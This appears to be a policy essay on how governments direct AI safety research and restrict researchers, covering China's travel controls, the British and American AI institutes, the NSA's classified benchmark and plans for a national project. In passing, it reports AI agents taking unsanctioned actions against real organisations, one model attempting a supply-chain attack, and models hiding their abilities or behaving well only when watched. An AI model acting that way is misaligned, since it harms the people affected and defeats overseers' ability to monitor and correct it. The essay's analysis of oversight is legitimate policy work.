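An AI engineer who has trained several large models remembers which methods failed and which small changes mattered, and can save a competitor months of costly experiments. A confidentiality agreement with a company in Hangzhou is hard to enforce against someone who now works in California. The consultancy Trivium saw the September regulation as a sign of how serious China is about stopping such transfers of knowledge, according to the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Chinese officials can also point out that the United States restricts its own citizens' work for Chinese chip companies.

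Poaching is a weaker justification, though a government may reasonably worry about losing people whose training it paid for. A better offer is not theft, and companies can respond with better pay or more interesting work. They could also ask employees to take a few months' paid leave before joining a competitor, so that the most sensitive details go out of date.

Fear of arrest abroad has some basis. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials worried AI executives could become bargaining chips too. That is a good reason to warn a founder about a trip to New York, and the 2025 advice did so while leaving the choice to the traveller. But it hardly explains requiring a researcher to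 get permission for a holiday in Thailand, unless officials also fear what the researcher might reveal or that they might not return.

### Qian's detention and the Chinese controls

The table compares Qian's detention with the two kinds of Chinese control. The approvals appear as Bloomberg's sources described them.

| | Qian, 1950–1955 | Travel approvals | Ban under article 4 for breaking technology export rules |
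|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | No foreign travel; permission needed to leave Los Angeles County from 1951 | Approval needed for each foreign trip | No foreign travel |
| **Duration** | About five years | No known end date | No fixed term |
| **Openness** | Known order against a named person | Unpublished list | Published rule; officials may withhold reasons |
| **Appeal** | Lawyer and hearing on deportation | No known procedure | Right to challenge, but the person may not be told how |

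Qian lived under much tighter restrictions than a listed researcher in Hangzhou, who can travel freely inside China and may get permission to go abroad. But Qian and his colleagues knew about the order and could protest it. A researcher who learns from an official that she is on an unpublished list may not know who put her there or what would get her off it.

The September regulation provides more procedure on paper than the reported list does, but procedure did little for Qian in the United States. His hearing was about whether he had been a Communist, not whether the government could make him stay, and he remained in California for more than four years after losing it. He got out because China wanted him and had American prisoners to bargain with. A foreign government is unlikely to bargain for a Chinese researcher whose own government will not let her leave.

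## Safety work under government direction

A government can change what researchers do without locking them in or out, by funding their team, setting its priorities and deciding which of its results the public sees. Britain and the United States have done this with their AI safety institutes since 2025, and American agencies now work directly with safety staff inside the labs.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

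Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to explore every kind of AI risk, including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which seems inconsistent with the rest of the announcement.

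Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

UK AISI kept working on loss of control after its renaming, though some observers had expected that work to fade. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok", which was a fair reading of the press release but wrong. A month after the renaming, UK AISI was hiring for two teams, control and alignment, whose job was to counter loss of control. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team described its subject as AI systems that could do egregious harm while acting on their own, outside human control.

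*Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of its own posts, allows a rough comparison of the institute's work before and after its renaming. It has about 25 posts from the year before and about 70 from the 20 months after. Only one of the earlier summaries mentions loss of control, while at least 15 of the later posts concern models that misbehave on their own, or ways to monitor and contain them. These include a test of whether models can copy themselves, a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, and work on catching models that hide their abilities from testers.

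This count relies on titles and short summaries. The institute clearly continued this work after changing its name, but it might have published even more had it kept the old one, because it grew and models became capable of more kinds of misbehaviour.

The work the institute dropped is harder to identify. None of its earlier publications mentions bias in the title or summary, so the change looks larger in its mandate than in its publications. The institute has also kept some research on society, including a September 2025 study of whether chatbots misinform voters and a February 2026 pilot on AI and productivity at work.

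Critics objected mainly to the mandate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, saw the partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI.

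Outsiders cannot easily check AI Now's concern. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including autonomous systems, but says the institute cannot publish all its methods and aims. It gives no details of the institute's work on dangerous science. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, also mentions exercises with national security partners. The defence work could have grown a great deal with little mention of it on the institute's blog.

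The institute has still published findings that embarrassed it. In 2026 it disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. The institute would have had little reason to publish either if it wanted only to warn about criminals and foreign powers.

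### The American centre stops publishing

Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in a statement quoted by CIO Dive. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Its parent agency, NIST (2025), called it the government's "primary point of contact" for companies that wanted their models tested.

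Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that someone has already seen, although that matters less now that AI agents have attacked real organisations during tests.

Before the renaming, the institute's best-known publications were its late-2024 joint reports with Britain on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its prominent public evaluations in 2026 were of Chinese models. It assessed DeepSeek V4, and in July the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities.

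CAISI was still testing American models, but the public heard less about it. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate companies' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its new director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking that CAISI resume publishing (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

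ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre had also changed its name again. In October, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI incidents with the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", or CAISSI. Later that month, the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Some of the centre's work therefore still reaches the public, but through other organisations.

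A company can be the only public source for the government's view of that company's product. CAISI's testers examined Fable 5's safeguards during the export dispute in June, and the public knows of their favourable verdict only from Anthropic. Anthropic may have reported it accurately, but outsiders cannot see how the testers reached it or whether they added reservations.

The pause also weakens the centre's own evaluators. They can still resign, but with fewer published findings they have less of a reputation outside the government and less evidence for any warning they want to make.

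### Cleared researchers at OpenAI

A government can also bring safety researchers into its work while a lab still employs them. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. According to the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), engineers with security clearances will help the government use OpenAI's models, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

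OpenAI quotes the contract's clauses on weapons and surveillance but describes the researchers' role only in its own words. It says they will be "in the loop" without explaining what that means. It could mean that a researcher reviews each new use before it begins, or reads a summary once a month. OpenAI adds only that its researchers will help improve the systems over time, and does not say that they can stop a mission.

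OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and will not install them on local devices, where the military might use them to power autonomous weapons. It also runs and updates the filters that check for forbidden uses, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

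Suppose a cleared alignment researcher notices that a model summarising battlefield reports tends to leave out those that contradict the commander's plan. She can raise this with cleared colleagues and officials. If the examples are classified, she cannot show them to the uncleared engineer who trained the model, who may be a foreign citizen unable to get a clearance. She could try to reproduce the fault with unclassified data and share that, but the fault might appear only with real intelligence reports. She also has to keep her clearance to do the job.

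But without her, perhaps nobody who understood the model's training would have seen the problem. Anthropic could not see how the military was using its models after delivery. OpenAI's arrangement is safer in this respect, if someone acts on what the researchers report.

It may also conflict with a rule the White House set three months later in NSPM-11. Under that rule, no company may be able to block an AI system the military depends on, or alter one without approval. A filter that OpenAI runs and updates could do both. If officials read the rule strictly, they would have to ask OpenAI to give up some of the control it presented as its main safeguard. The cleared researchers would then matter more, as one of the few safeguards left.

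### The NSA's classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for testing new models. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark, and the NSA director consults other agencies before deciding whether it passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

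The order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put Anthropic's two newest models under export controls, so a lab might well worry about what would happen if it declined to take part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

The order gives CAISI no role of its own and only requires the other agencies to consult the director of its parent agency. OpenAI and other companies had wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The NSA has far more cyber experts than CAISI and knows more about real attacks, which is a good reason to involve it, but it is also a spy agency that could use a model's hacking capabilities itself.

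Almost everything about the process is secret. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). That month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In the autumn, despite an agreement in September, the administration refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

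Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, and a good hacking test may contain security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. These are reasons to keep the test itself secret, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding the programme's rules or the names of the companies in it.

The NSA and the agencies it works with can check a result, and so can the developer if officials share the assessment. An outside researcher who suspects that the benchmark misses an important skill cannot show it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models by it. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the labs they would assess.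 These centres would catch some errors, but the Pentagon pays for much of their work, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the government.

The benchmark also covers only cyber skills. A model that was poor at hacking but good at lying to its users could fall below the threshold, and the order would then give the government no early look at it. Hacking tests provide some evidence about loss of control, since a model needs hacking skills to break out of a test environment, but they do not measure whether it would try to.

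### "Steerability" and "controllability"

NSPM-11's research priorities include steerability and controllability. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

Both definitions cover a good deal of ordinary safety work. Alignment researchers make a model more steerable when they train it not to cheat on a task, and more controllable when they build an alarm for suspicious actions and a way to shut it down. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability".

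The memorandum's definition of steerability does not specify who sets the objectives or whether they are good. If a commander told an intelligence model to hide its results from an inspector and it did, the model would be perfectly steerable by that definition. The commander would probably be breaking other rules in the memorandum, but a researcher who trained the model to refuse such an order might be making it less steerable. Many alignment researchers want models to refuse some instructions, and an agency could cut funding for that work while sincerely claiming to support alignment.

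Controllability has a different gap. Monitoring only a system's actions and results may not reveal that a model is behaving well because it has detected the monitoring. Researchers try to detect this by studying what happens inside the model. The term "operation" is broad enough to include that research, but an agency with a tight budget could leave it out.

The memorandum also told the NSA and other agencies to standardise their methods for testing AI within 120 days, "at appropriate classification levels". They are to publish the methods only "where appropriate". If they classify a new way of detecting deception, it could protect military systems while the labs keep releasing commercial models without it.

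### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Researchers can lose their jobs over outside contact even when no government is involved. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

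The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A lab has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets that could help a competitor or a hacker, but an outside evaluator cannot do its work if the lab's staff are afraid to talk to it, and a single message could raise both concerns.

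The three could at least give their side in a published letter, which the press reported, and they remained free to work for another lab or for METR. If the disputed information had been classified, they might have faced prosecution and lost their clearances, and could not have described it in their defence. A state claim on safety work would therefore add criminal penalties to a problem that already exists at private employers.

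### Plans for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher whom OpenAI dismissed, made the best-known forecast of a government AI project. He lost his job in April 2024, by his account mainly for sharing a document on safety and security with outside researchers. Two months later, in *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site and their companies to take part through contracts or a joint venture.

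Aschenbrenner argued that private labs could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies and that elected governments should control a technology with such military power. He also argued that good security would preserve the American lead, and that a government project could use some of that lead for safety work. The project would need strict vetting, clearances, constant monitoring, separation between teams and less freedom for staff to leave. The limit on leaving goes further than anything the Manhattan Project formally imposed on its civilian scientists.

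Critics doubt that centralisation would bring these benefits. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that merging the labs would concentrate power dangerously and might not slow the race with China or improve security. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

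The two sides disagree partly about what a project would do with its lead. With no domestic competitor about to release a model, managers could spend another three months on testing. But they would still be racing China, and officials who had justified the project by that race would find it hard to order a pause. A merger would also leave safety researchers without alternative employers. An evaluator who resigns from OpenAI today can go to Anthropic, but one who resigned from a single national project would have to leave frontier work or, if the government allowed it, go abroad.

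No such project exists yet. *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. Congress had to pass a law to create the Space Force, and most of its first members transferred voluntarily from the Air Force. A similar AI Force would probably start with existing service members, and it would not take over the labs.

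In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) made a more limited argument in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, calling the security of frontier labs a national security responsibility rather than "a private business decision". The government could take on that responsibility and leave the companies in private hands. NSPM-11 already lets agencies help willing labs with vetting, joint attack tests and data centre protection.

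The table lists the likely terms for a safety researcher under each approach, assuming that an AI Force would copy the Space Force's rules and that government security for the labs would build on NSPM-11.

| Approach | Employment | Clearances | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aschenbrenner's project** | At a secure site, for the government or a company under contract; harder to leave | Required for core staff | Almost none on core research |
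| **AI Force** | Military service, with some civilian posts | Required for most posts | Review before publication |
| **Government security for private labs** | Same employer; free to resign | Vetting for many; clearances for those who receive secret information | Lab decides, except for classified material |

Government security for private labs would preserve the most freedom and address the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case, the risk of theft. It would also be the easiest to extend. A lab might begin by vetting the few people who can copy a model's weights, then add everyone who uses unreleased models, and eventually ask officials to review papers. Each step could be reasonable, but a researcher might end up with most of the restrictions of a national project without anyone having decided to create one.

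### What the state can add

Governments can pay for safety work that companies have little reason to fund. The Alignment Project, which the British institute runs with partners, has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 research projects. Public money can support a mathematician who needs three years to find out whether a method works, while a lab's safety team usually has to help with the next release.

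State evaluators also have less reason to hurry, because a civil servant's pay does not depend on the launch. An evaluator at a lab who asks for another month of tests is asking her employer to give up revenue, and the delay may reduce the value of her own shares. The 30 days in Trump's order could also ease the pressure to hurry, although 30 days is short for a thorough test and the order doesn't let the government stop a release.

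Secret information, which private evaluators could not get by working harder, may be the government's most valuable contribution. Government weapons scientists may know which step in making a weapon defeats most people who try, but a biologist who sees only published research may not, and so cannot judge whether a model's answer would help someone past that step. Britain's institute designs its cyber tests with the National Cyber Security Centre, which investigates real attacks.

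### Warnings about the state's own systems

The same partnerships can narrow the research, because an agency that fights hackers and spies will naturally ask safety researchers about those threats. The American record since 2025 fits this pattern, with public reports on Chinese models and a benchmark that tests only cyber skills. Nothing in the American arrangements prevents this narrowing. Government direction does not have to have this effect, however. Britain's institute works closely with defence and intelligence agencies and still studies models that deceive or escape.

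The more serious danger is that unfavorable findings go unpublished. The American government has less reason to publicize a finding that the Pentagon's own model misleads commanders than one that a Chinese model has weak safeguards, and the agency that paid for the evaluation may be the one using the model. Nobody has shown that American officials stopped CAISI's reports to hide a particular warning, though outsiders probably could not tell if they had. The reported reason for the pause was that agencies needed to carry out the new order, which was plausible in June but is less convincing after five months.

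Britain's disclosure shows that a government body can publish bad news about itself, but the institute was reporting an accident in its own tests. There is no public example in either country of a government body disclosing a fault in a system that the country's forces were using.

Governments could reduce the danger without revealing anything useful to an enemy by publishing a list of the evaluations they have carried out, with the date, model and type of risk for each, even when the results stay secret. Members of Congress or Parliament with the right clearances would then know which reports to ask for, and an evaluator who had found something alarming could point them to the relevant report without disclosing a classified fact.
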